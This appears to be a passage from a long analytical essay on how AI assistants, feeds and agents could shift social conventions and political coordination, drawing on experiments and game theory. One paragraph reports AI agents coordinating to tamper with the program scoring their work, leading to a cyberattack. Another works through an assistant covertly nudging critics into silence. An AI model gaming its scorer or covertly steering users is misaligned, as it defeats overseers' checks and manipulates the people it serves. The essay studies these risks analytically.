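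These results assume that users know what they see and how many others see it, but don't consider why the platform chose it. A user who knew that the platform was hiding reluctant people's posts would infer that the missing posts were less enthusiastic than average, and the model's solution would no longer hold. Chitiva and Hernández defend the assumption by arguing that users of large platforms can't observe the algorithm. That is reasonable for the details of a ranking system, but less so for a crude bias that newspapers have reported.

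The model also has only one equilibrium for each feed, so the platform can shift activity only by degrees. It can't switch users from general obedience to general refusal, as a change of expectations could in the tax example. In a game with several equilibria, a small shift might have a much larger effect if it pushed people past a threshold.

### The experiment on X

The clearest evidence from a real feed concerns people's own opinions. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, reports an experiment they ran in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

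People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

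Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led people who switched to it to follow more accounts of conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

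The survey did not ask what users thought other people believed, so it can't show whether the feed changed their expectations of each other. The posts in the feeds provide some indirect evidence. About 600 to 800 participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3 per cent in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 52.4 and 54.2 per cent, so the algorithm did not change which side appeared to be in the majority for either group.

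Posts in the algorithmic feed had far more visible support, averaging about 13,200 likes compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. Users may have concluded that the opinions they read were more common than they had thought, but a post with thousands of likes can also be more persuasive or better written. Separating these effects would require asking people to estimate others' views before and after the switch, as the researchers in Riyadh did with husbands.

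### A few assistants advising everyone

Unlike the platform in Chitiva and Hernández's model, assistants can recommend an action. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a large population whose members meet at random to play a game, each following the advice of one of a few AI systems. Each system tries to maximise its own users' payoffs, without information about which system is advising the people they meet.

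In a single round, shared advice changes the possible outcomes only if one system advises people in more than one role. If one assistant advised all the landlords in a city and another advised all the tenants, the equilibria would be the same as if everyone decided alone. But an assistant that advises both sides takes into account what each does to the other.

In one of their examples, two people each lose 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 5. One system advises 90 per cent of the population and another advises the remaining 10 per cent. The large system's users mostly meet each other, so it advises them to cooperate. The small system's users also mostly meet the large system's users, so it advises them to defect. On average, the large system's users lose 2.3 and the small system's users lose 0.4.

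This outcome is not a correlated equilibrium among the users themselves, because a user of the large system who ignored its advice and defected would lose only 0.4 instead of 2.3. Shaki and colleagues assume that users follow the advice, and without that assumption this kind of cooperation would fail.

In coordination games, members of the larger group do better. Suppose three people each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority split a prize of 100. If two systems again have 90 and 10 per cent of users, and each picks one number at random for all its users, users of the large system win 34.7 on average and users of the small one 21.3. The model keeps the systems' shares of users fixed, but real users could switch. In a society where people mainly need to match each other, they would have a reason to move to the biggest assistant, which would make it even bigger.

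### How alike the answers of different models are

Assistants from different companies can coordinate people if they tend to give the same answers. Ballestero and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as to name a city. Two different models agreed 37 per cent of the time, and two copies of the same model agreed 58 per cent of the time.

These figures suggest that competition would make assistants' answers only moderately less uniform. Suppose three assistants have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of users. Two users chosen at random would have the same assistant 38 per cent of the time, so their assistants' answers would match about 45 per cent of the time. That is less than the 58 per cent expected if everybody used the same model, but about three times the rate for two people choosing by themselves.

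Similar answers also make second opinions less useful. A user who checks one assistant against another may take their agreement as confirmation, when both are repeating something common in their training data. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment suggests that such agreement is persuasive.

Deciding whether to join a strike is very different from naming a city, however, and assistants with detailed information about their users may tailor their answers. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) cites studies of strategic games in which language models' choices varied with the game, the model, the wording of the prompt and the information they had about their opponents. Agreement on simple questions is therefore weak evidence that rival assistants would give the same advice in a political crisis.

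### Open advice and secret advice

An assistant's influence also depends on what its users know about each other's advice.

| What users know | Example | Why they might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is getting the same advice | The assistant announces that it is telling every taxpayer to refuse in March | Each expects the others to refuse |
| The odds, but not the others' advice | The mediator in the game of chicken | Each can work out what the others will probably do |
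| Only their own advice | The assistant quietly tells every taxpayer to refuse in March | The advice seems good in itself, or they trust the assistant |

If an assistant secretly gave every taxpayer the same advice, it would help a tax revolt no more than the letters under the door would, unless they trusted the assistant blindly.

Secret correlation is more powerful when each person can safely follow the advice alone. In the town where 100 critics and 100 supporters of a tax post online, 70 of the critics will stop posting if the critics' share of posts falls below 40 per cent. Suppose an assistant suggests to 34 of these cautious critics that they hold their drafts until next week, giving each a plausible personal reason. The critics' share falls to just under 40 per cent, so the other 36 stop as well. A week later, only the 30 most determined critics are still posting, and the 34 don't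 start again because the critics' share is still too low for them. The assistant has silenced 70 people without using a fake account or making a false statement, and none of the 34 needed to expect anything of the others.

### Rival systems and users who ignore advice

For open advice to start a tax revolt, the number of people who use an assistant and follow its advice has to exceed 500. Suppose that everyone else pays:

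| Taxpayers using the assistant | Share of them who follow it | People refusing | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90% | 810 | 1.23 |
| 600 | 90% | 540 | 1.85 |
| 600 | 70% | 420 | 2.38 |
| 400 | 90% | 360 | 2.78 |

Refusing costs less than paying the tax of 2 only in the top two rows. An assistant with 400 users can't bring about a revolt unless others join in, even if all its users obey. The users also have to know roughly how many people will follow, and a rival that tells its own users to pay makes this harder to judge. Rival systems are a weaker safeguard against silencing critics, because the assistant in the town needed to reach only 34 of them.

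Competing companies may still push people in the same direction. Shaki and colleagues prove that rival AI systems, like people who meet repeatedly, can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour if they give enough weight to future payoffs. Each system sees what people did but not which system advised them, so it can't tell which rival broke the pattern. In the proof, the systems take turns under inspection, and the one under inspection occasionally makes secret test moves. If a rival deviates at the same moment, the combined change is larger than the inspected system could have caused alone, which clears the inspected system. If there are too many deviations and none is that large, the other systems punish the inspected one. The proof shows that such cooperation is possible, but not that any real system would learn it.

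People tend to follow advice, at least in laboratories. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews experiments with mediators and reports that the vast majority of participants follow the recommendations, though it is hard to establish why. Shaki and colleagues cite a study in which participants agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answers in 9 of 13 cases. But a participant who believes a wrong answer risks much less than someone who joins a revolt.

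Zhao and colleagues relax the definition of correlated equilibrium so that players tolerate a limited loss from following a recommendation, which widens the range of recommendations they will follow. In the game of chicken, a player willing to give up a payoff of 1 would yield every time if the mediator asked, because daring against someone who yields gives 7 instead of 6. Loyal users of a trusted assistant might accept such losses without noticing them.

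People who let an AI agent act for them commit themselves more than people who only take its advice, because they accept its decisions before knowing what they are. Forges and Ray describe a two-player game whose only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. A mediator could randomly choose combinations of actions that give each player an average of 4, but a player who heard her own instructions would sometimes do better by ignoring them. In one case, following them gives her 2 and switching gives her 4. If she has to decide whether to commit to the scheme before hearing her instructions, she accepts, because rejecting it would give her at most 2.67. An agent with standing permission to pay its users' bills could therefore coordinate them in ways that an adviser could not.

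### What happens if people find out

Exposure weakens some kinds of coordination and strengthens others. The advice in the game of chicken fails if the players tell each other what they were advised, and the platform's influence in Chitiva and Hernández's model depends on users not recognizing how it selects what they see. But if taxpayers discovered that an assistant had secretly told all of them to refuse to pay in March, each would learn that the others had received the same advice. A journalist who exposed the scheme could therefore help the refusal succeed even after the secret campaign had failed.

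Outsiders can detect some forms of correlation. In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to measure which posts the algorithm favoured, without the company's help. Correlated advice is harder to detect by checking one user at a time. Suppose an assistant tells each user to refuse the tax in one month out of ten. Any single user's record would look the same whether the assistant chose the months separately for each user or chose the same months for everyone. An auditor with 50 test accounts could see the difference, because separate choices would give about five accounts the advice to refuse in a typical month, while a common choice would give it to all 50 or none.

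The auditor would still have to test in the right month, because an assistant making a common choice has a 28 per cent chance of going a whole year without telling anyone to refuse. If its operator saved coordinated advice for a single day, such as the day of a coup or a disputed election, earlier tests would find nothing. An assistant that remembers its users might also treat new test accounts differently from people it has advised for years.

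## How well settled conventions resist engineered change

Secret advice, tailored feeds and fake crowds can change what people expect of each other for a while. Shifting power also requires dislodging a convention that people have followed for years and some earn a living by protecting. How hard this is depends largely on how many others each person needs to see change before changing too.

### A hundred people in a square

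In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square, each ready to join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person will riot alone, one needs one other rioter, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The person who will riot alone breaks a window. Each person who joins then brings in the next, as in the earlier example of ten protesters, until all hundred are rioting.

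Now suppose the person who needed one other rioter before joining needs two instead. One man breaks a window, and nobody joins him. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, so anyone who surveyed both crowds would find them almost identical.

One hired rioter would be enough to set off the second crowd. The number rioting would rise to two, both of the people who need two would join, and the rest would follow. Online, one fake account might have the same effect. But the organiser would have to know where the chain was broken. If the gap were between 40 and 60, one extra rioter would make no lasting difference.

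The thousand taxpayers' behavior is harder to change because they all have the same threshold. None of them gains by refusing until 500 others do, so nobody starts a chain of refusals.

### Why the safer convention lasts

Some conventions also survive accidents better than others. In a version of the tax example with only two neighbours, refusing costs 1 if both refuse and 10 if only one does. A neighbour who thinks the other equally likely to pay or refuse expects refusing to cost 5.50, so she pays the tax of 2. Game theorists call paying the risk-dominant choice, meaning the one that does better when the other person is equally likely to choose either option.

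In 1993, the economist H. Peyton Young studied how a population playing games like this one behaves over a very long time. In his model, people look at a sample of recent choices and pick the best reply, but occasionally choose at random. Sometimes enough random choices accumulate to tip the population from one convention to the other. Young proved that when random choices are rare, a population with two options of this kind spends nearly all its time in the risk-dominant convention.

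Suppose each person looks at ten recent choices before deciding whether to pay. If everyone has been paying, she will refuse only when at least nine of the ten people refused. If everyone has been refusing, she will go back to paying when as few as two of the ten paid. If one choice in every hundred is random, two payers will appear in about one of every 230 samples drawn when everyone has been refusing, while nine refusers will appear in about one of every 100 quadrillion samples drawn when everyone has been paying.

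Young's result is a poor guide to when a convention will fall, because the wait could be longer than any state lasts. But it does suggest that a campaign to start a tax revolt would have to keep supporting the revolt afterwards, while a return to paying taxes would largely sustain itself.

### Neighbours and memory

Most people watch their own acquaintances more closely than the whole population. *Awareness in collective decision-making*, by Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), describes the standard model, in which each person plays a coordination game with every neighbour in a network. Someone with two neighbours who follow a new convention and three who follow the old one will switch only if matching on the new one is worth at least one and a half times as much as matching on the old one.

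A close-knit group can therefore keep an old convention indefinitely. If the old and new conventions are equally good, the group can hold out as long as each member has at least half of her ties inside it. If the new convention is worth twice as much, each member needs at least two-thirds. Pioneers who adopt that better convention can keep it if each has at least a third of her ties to other pioneers. But these thresholds apply only when the benefit of following a convention depends on what a person's own contacts do. A village can keep its own dialect, but if its 50 inhabitants are the only people who refuse the tax, the ruler's officers can fine all of them.

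Memory slows change too. In Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated agents copy the convention they have seen most often around them over several steps, so a long memory favours the old convention. A few committed agents who moved around the network still overturned it in most set-ups, given enough time. However, the model does not include police, who may arrest a real organiser travelling from town to town.

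### Experiments with people

Estimates of the critical mass, the share of a population that must switch before the rest follow, used to range from 10 to 40 per cent. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured it directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants were paired at random, and both partners typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Nobody could see what the group as a whole was doing. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to insist on another.

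In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent confederates, at least 72 per cent were. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent, and in one case a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A quarter of the group can be enough because people judge from small samples. The participants behaved roughly as if they each remembered their last dozen encounters and used whichever name had been more common. If 15 per cent of the group insist on the new name, the chance that more than half of a dozen random partners used it is about 0.07 per cent. At 25 per cent, the chance is about twenty times higher, at 1.4 per cent. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, and beyond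 a certain point people switch faster than they switch back. Longer memories make these chance majorities rarer and so raise the critical mass, though it stayed well below half in the simulations. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent figure is not universal.

Neither name in that experiment was better than the other, but political change usually has supporters who want it. Even when people share reasons to change, they often fail to do so because those who move early are penalised, as Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) observe in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*. To try to predict when this happens, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) put 1,020 people into 54 small societies for *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. Everyone repeatedly met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from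 blue, but people's payoffs changed one by one until all of them would have been better off with green. Anyone who failed to match their partner paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first to switch paid most.

If *b* is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the largest penalty, the threshold share of people who must switch before the rest gain by following is 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*. The threshold is 43 per cent when the gain is 14 per cent of the penalty, and falls to 30 per cent when the gain is 40 per cent of the penalty. Some people will switch earlier because they think their example will speed up the change. The model allowed for them and predicted that societies would change only if the threshold was below about 35 per cent.

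It was right about 96 per cent of the societies. Some societies kept choosing blue even though the participants knew how everyone's preferences were shifting and that most of them would rather have switched, so an honest opinion poll would have told them little. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and kept the bad convention going.

Loyalty to a group can block change even when the payoffs favour it. Sönke Ehret and colleagues ran an experiment around the 2020 US elections, reported in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022). Groups first settled on one of two options, and then the incentives shifted towards the other. The groups moved quickly when the options had neutral labels, but remained in costly disagreement when the labels were partisan images, even though the payoffs were the same. A threshold model in *Tipping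 pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) also shows that the same intervention can tip a population, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on how much people lose by changing and how they weigh their own interests against others'.

### From naming faces to paying taxes

The naming experiment supports the central claim of the coordination theory. A settled equilibrium collapsed although nobody's payoffs had changed, because people came to expect their next partner to use a different name. But the 25 per cent figure does not apply to obedience, because a state has protections that a naming convention lacks.

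In the naming game, both players lose money when they fail to match, so the majority lose money when paired with stubborn confederates. Taxpayers lose nothing when someone else refuses to pay, so if a quarter of the thousand refused on principle, the other 750 would keep paying without inconvenience.

The naming experiments also had no equivalent of the officers a ruler pays to enforce a tax. Those officers can remove the committed minority, which none of the experiments allowed. If 300 people refused to pay the tax on principle and the officers jailed 100 of them each month, all of them would be in jail after three months.

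### Conventions among AI agents

AI agents may come to pay people's bills, answer on their behalf or do some of an official's work, so conventions among the agents could directly affect political power. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of agents, usually 24 copies of the same language model, play a naming game with letters for names. Each agent saw the results of its last five encounters and had no information about the rest of the group. All four models tested, three from Meta and one from Anthropic, settled on shared names.

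Some letters won much more often than others, even when a single agent with no history chose evenly between them. The difference came from how agents reacted when they failed to match. After one model had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Asymmetries like this added up until most groups settled on M.

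They also made some conventions far easier to overturn. Depending on the model and the letter, the critical mass ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent. One model abandoned its weaker convention without any committed agents.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the known result. They also argued that agents who keep using a name after a successful match will eventually agree, so their agreement is trivial. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the training data contains nothing about which name should win. They argued that if each pair stuck to its first successful name, different pairs would hold on to different names and the group might never agree. They added that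 a model reciting the textbook solution would keep the established name when a minority challenged it.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives each side some support. Several of the 12 small open models it tested in a ten-name naming game agreed from the first encounter, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the list in its own random order, those models took longer but still converged on the same name. They started with a shared preference, so they were neither repeating a memorised experiment nor negotiating much. The dispute matters most to researchers who want to use such agents as stand-ins for people, while someone attacking a population of agents needs to know only how they behave.

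The models did a poor job of reproducing human tipping points. Bin Tareaf could measure a critical mass for seven of them, and none of the seven values fell in the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. Two models tipped when the minority made up 20 per cent of the group, and five needed 30 per cent or more. These figures are rough because he tried only a few minority sizes, and the human range itself comes from ten groups. The models were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

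### Who talks to whom

Agents in these games usually meet at random, unlike real agents and people. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents using the measured responses of four language models. In the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, the median critical mass was 16 per cent when the committed agents were placed at random, 35 per cent when they had the fewest connections, and 3 per cent when they had the most. For most of the models, networks were also easier to tip than populations in which any agent could meet any other, so tests with random meetings can make a convention look safer than it is.

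Whoever decides which agents meet can also keep a population divided. Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested this with groups of ten language-model agents in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*. Agents with no record of past encounters did not end in agreement in any of 45 runs. Agents with a record, drawn from several models, all agreed at the end of 78 out of 126 runs when they met at random, but only 21 when the software paired agents with similar preferences. A feed that introduces like-minded people to each other might similarly keep a new convention from spreading, although nobody has shown this with human users.

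Agents can also converge on misconduct outside such games. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised joint efforts to tamper with the program that was scoring their work, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody measured a critical mass in that case, so it doesn't show how few agents it takes to start coordinated cheating.

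### Reaching a convention by a detour

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured how many committed agents it takes to move a large population between every pair of eight conventions. They combined experiments on four language models with a mathematical model of large groups. The number needed often differed greatly with the direction of the change. In one population, 3 per cent of agents could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63 per cent. How hard a convention is to replace can therefore depend on the alternative, so no single number describes its stability.

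This makes detours possible. Suppose a committed group must make up 60 per cent of a population to move the rest directly from A to B, but only 15 per cent to move them from A to C and 20 per cent from C to B. A committed group of 20 per cent can then reach B in two steps. Some of the detours that Flint and colleagues found led to conventions that no direct campaign could reach. However, fewer than 10 per cent of routes with one stop needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route. Making a third option available, without promoting it, more often reduced the number needed.

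In one case, a group making up 14 per cent of the population succeeded by briefly promoting a third word before switching to the one it wanted. A direct campaign would have needed 17 per cent. The population returned to the old word if the group switched too early, and settled on the third word if it switched too late.

People could also get stuck at an intermediate step between two conventions. Flint and colleagues mention research in Somalia on whether an intermediate practice could help communities give up female genital cutting, or would itself become entrenched. Taxpayers might likewise begin by paying late, which looks less defiant than refusing, and paying late could then become the lasting convention. The study is weak evidence about how often an intermediate step would work in politics, because its agents had no reason to prefer one word to another and faced no ruler who could anticipate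 the second step.

### Where a ruler is protected and where he is exposed

A ruler's best protection is a heavy penalty that falls only on people who disobey. It makes obedience the safer choice, and the ruler can raise it when a campaign begins to grow. Loyalty to a party or a nation adds further protection, since people may accept losses to avoid joining the other side. Both protections can work even when subjects know what their neighbours want, so correcting their beliefs may not be enough to remove them.

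The ruler is more vulnerable to defection by the officers who impose the penalties than by the taxpayers. If ten of his 20 officers refused orders on principle, the other ten could safely join them, and the taxpayers could then stop paying without risk. A campaign among the officers would need only those ten, about 1 per cent of the 1,020 people involved, while a campaign among the taxpayers would need 500. The false coup reports of 2025 reached millions of people, but apparently nobody in a position like that of the officers.

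Replacing the officers with AI agents could reduce this weakness or make it worse. Twenty people have different thresholds and loyalties, and a few stubborn ones may be enough to keep the others from switching sides, whereas twenty copies of one model would tend to react alike. If the copies took their cues from each other as well as from the ruler, they might be almost impossible to turn, or one compromised copy might cause the rest to switch. Testing them against one rival set of orders would not show how they would respond to others, because their resistance could differ greatly from one set to another.

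## AI tools that help dispersed groups act together

A convention that nearly everyone dislikes can last because the people who would change it are scattered. The thousand taxpayers don't know how many of them oppose the tax, have no shared plan for ending it, and have no assurance that the others will act. Software can help with each problem. Opinion-mapping tools can show people how many others agree with them, AI assistants can draft and circulate a plan, and a conditional pledge can commit each person to act only once enough others have promised to.

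### Counting the people who agree

Polis is an open-source program for collecting opinions from large groups. An organiser posts a topic and some short statements about it. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to each other, but they can add statements for others to vote on. The program then groups people who voted alike and shows where the groups differ and what most people accept.

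According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), Polis became better known after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement used it in 2014–15. A Taiwanese consultation on regulating Uber followed. In 2018 Aufstehen, a new left-wing movement in Germany, used Polis to ask its early supporters what it should stand for, and more than 33,000 people took part.

For people planning to act together, the number of opponents matters more than the percentage. Suppose 300 of the thousand taxpayers join a Polis conversation and 290 of them oppose the tax. That is 97 per cent of participants, but refusing to pay is cheaper than paying only if more than 500 people refuse. The other 700 taxpayers may have stayed away because they don't mind the tax.

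The design of Polis also affects what people learn about each other. The program looks for between two and five groups, so people who agree on almost everything will normally still appear as at least two camps. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations, with a median of 332 participants. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number of groups matched the published number in only 70 of 112 conversations.

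The formula that decides which statement to show next favours agreement. If 30 people have all agreed with one statement and 30 others have all disagreed with another, the first gets 961 times as much weight in the draw, other things being equal. "This tax should go" would keep appearing, while "This tax is fair" would almost vanish once enough people had rejected it. Taxpayers would find it easier to discover their shared opposition if somebody had worded it as a complaint. (A bug switched the formula off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

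The organiser has more direct control. Organisers in Gelauff's sample wrote a median of 23 opening statements. In about half of the conversations, participants' statements appeared only after the organiser approved them, and participants never learned whether theirs had been approved. A government running such a consultation could approve complaints about the tax but reject a proposal that everybody stop paying it in March.

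AI makes it practical to collect opinions in people's own words. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that involved more than 1,500 Americans, took two weeks and cost about $10,000. The resulting guidelines for AI assistants, on subjects such as vaccines and wars, had the support of 75 to 81 per cent of people, including at least 70 per cent of each political party. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes a later project in which over 2,500 Americans discussed their beliefs and voted on propositions that an AI had drawn from the conversations. A sample chosen to resemble the country is better evidence of what people who usually stay silent think than responses collected through an open web link.

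An AI summary can still misstate the balance of opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries systematically under-represented minority views. That would make a majority look more united than it is, so some of the people organisers count on might not turn up.

### Agreeing on a text

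People who know that they are a majority may still want different things. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, helps small groups write a statement that their members can accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the procedure:

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
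2. One language model writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule turns the predicted rankings into a shortlist or a single winner.
4. Members vote on the leading candidates and criticise the winner, and the machine revises it in the same way.

The 2023 experiments had 5,734 participants, all UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. After the round of criticism, the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight, unlike the summaries in the test of 18 models.

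These groups had at most five members. To reach a thousand people, Tessler and colleagues suggest seating them at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables ten at a time until one statement is left. They have not tested this on real groups. The seating could matter a good deal, because 200 people who oppose a proposal would be outnumbered at all 100 tables if they sat two to a table, but would fill 20 tables and write those tables' statements if they sat together.

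Participants in the experiments never spoke to each other directly. Tessler and colleagues point out that this lets people be frank but gives them little chance to build trust, which people need more when they are about to take a risk together than when they are writing a report.

A newer system also removes the need for participants to be present. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where each user's AI agent joins debates for them, using what it has learned about the user in interviews. Users can correct anything their agent writes. But opinions that agents wrote unsupervised were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own assumptions were replacing what the agents knew about their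 users. If so, counting agents' opinions could produce a false majority even if nobody intended to deceive.

### Turning a text into a plan

An AI assistant can quickly turn an agreed demand into a plan. It can draft and translate a leaflet, compare a few hundred calendars and send reminders. Movements used to need an office full of volunteers for this work, and the police could easily find those volunteers.

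Everyone also has to receive the same plan. A faulty translation that gave some taxpayers the wrong month would lead them to act at a different time from the rest, as tailored advice could. Publishing every version side by side would let people catch such mistakes and see that the others have the same instructions.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, said that if AI made it easy for large numbers of people to coordinate, the majority could become much more powerful than in the past. She added that a tool for coordinating people would also help those planning a coup.

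### A pledge that binds only if enough people sign

A plan still leaves each taxpayer wondering whether she will be the only one to follow it. Suppose the taxpayers can sign a promise to refuse the tax in March if at least 501 of them have signed by the end of February. If fewer sign, the promise lapses and everyone pays as usual. Assume for now that signers keep their word and that signing is safe. A taxpayer deciding whether to sign faces three possibilities:

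1. Fewer than 500 others sign. The pledge lapses whatever she does, and she pays 2.
2. Exactly 500 others sign. If she doesn't sign, the pledge lapses and she pays 2. If she does, it takes effect and her expected fine is 1,000/501, just under 2.
3. More than 500 others sign. The pledge takes effect without her, and refusing is then cheaper than paying whether or not she has signed.

Signing the pledge never leaves her worse off, and she never has to refuse alone. Without it, she would have to be about 89 per cent sure that the others would refuse before it made sense to join them, but she can sign without knowing anything about their intentions. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work the same way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

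The first difficulty is that people may break their word, and a threshold of 501 leaves no margin for this.

| People who sign | Share who keep their word | People refusing | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 100% | 501 | 2.00 (just under the tax) |
| 501 | 90% | 451 | 2.22 |
| 601 | 90% | 541 | 1.85 |
| 667 | 80% | 534 | 1.87 |
| 667 | 70% | 467 | 2.14 |

People may break promises that are hard to keep. In 2016 the Free State Project, an American libertarian campaign, reached the 20,000 promises to move to New Hampshire that it needed to put its pledge into effect. Five years later, most of the signers had not moved. Refusing a tax takes less effort than moving house, but it would still be prudent to set a higher threshold to allow for broken promises, even though it would be harder to reach.

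If everyone can see how many people have signed, the pledge gives a signer grounds for confidence that the others will keep their word, but it doesn't reduce the confidence she needs on the day. If 800 people have signed, and she thinks that either all the others will keep their word or none will, she should refuse only when she is at least 91 per cent sure that they all will.

AI agents could make the pledge harder to break. If each signer's agent withheld the March payment and released it only if the pledge failed, no signer could quietly back out. The signers would then have to trust the company running the agents instead of each other.

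Signers also have to trust whoever keeps the list. If the names are public from the start, the ruler can punish the first hundred signers and frighten off the rest. Keeping the names secret until the 501st person signs protects the early signers, unless the police seize the list or its keeper sells it. People can't easily check a secret count, but cryptography can help prove that the total is correct without revealing names. It can't prove that the signers are sincere.

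The ruler's agents can sign too. If 100 of the 501 signers work for him, only 401 people refuse when the pledge takes effect, and the expected fine is 2.49. The honest signers lose money and will be slower to sign the next pledge. A threshold of 601 would protect them from 100 infiltrators, but not from software that can create any number of fake signers.

### Protest without a change of opinion in Russia

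The best evidence that communication tools help people act together predates AI assistants. In December 2011, Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether the social network VK contributed to the protests, using data from 625 cities, 133 of which had protests on the first weekend after the vote.

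Cities with many VK users may differ from other cities in ways that also make protest likely, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead used chance variation in where VK's first users came from. The network's founder, Pavel Durov, recruited them from among his fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University, and they brought in friends from home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years than in earlier or later ones still had more VK users in 2011.

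Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that 10 per cent more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. An *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* has since appeared, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

VK increased protest even though cities with more users gave the government more support, both in elections and in a survey a few weeks before the protests. The effect on protest grew with the size of the city and appeared only once VK use had passed a certain level. In larger cities, protests were smaller or rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook, although both networks carried news of the fraud. These findings fit the coordination theory well, since people became more likely to protest even though they did not think worse of their rulers.

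The study can't show that expectations about turnout were responsible. People also learned on VK where and when to meet, and could see which of their friends were going, which may have shamed some into joining them.

### When news of a crowd keeps people at home

An experiment in Hong Kong did isolate those expectations, and the result went against the coordination theory. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 1,200 university students before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. The students said whether they planned to march and guessed what percentage of the others planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of them that the true figure was 17 per cent.

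Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of turnout and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high lowered theirs and became more likely to march, as free-riding would produce. Cantoni and colleagues also found signs of two other motives. Students thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown, and some may have valued a small march more because it showed their commitment.

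Only 3 per cent of the students, about 37 people, reported marching, so the finding depends on the choices of a few. Cantoni and colleagues also doubt that it holds everywhere. They expect free-riding to be strongest in long-running movements under governments that allow some dissent, where people can expect another march next year. In a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or crush his opponents, people may have more reason to join a large crowd, because it protects them.

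Organisers therefore can't assume that a tool forecasting a huge turnout will help them. In Hong Kong, such a forecast might have kept many people at home. A conditional pledge only partly solves this problem, because people who expect it to reach its threshold anyway can let others sign instead.

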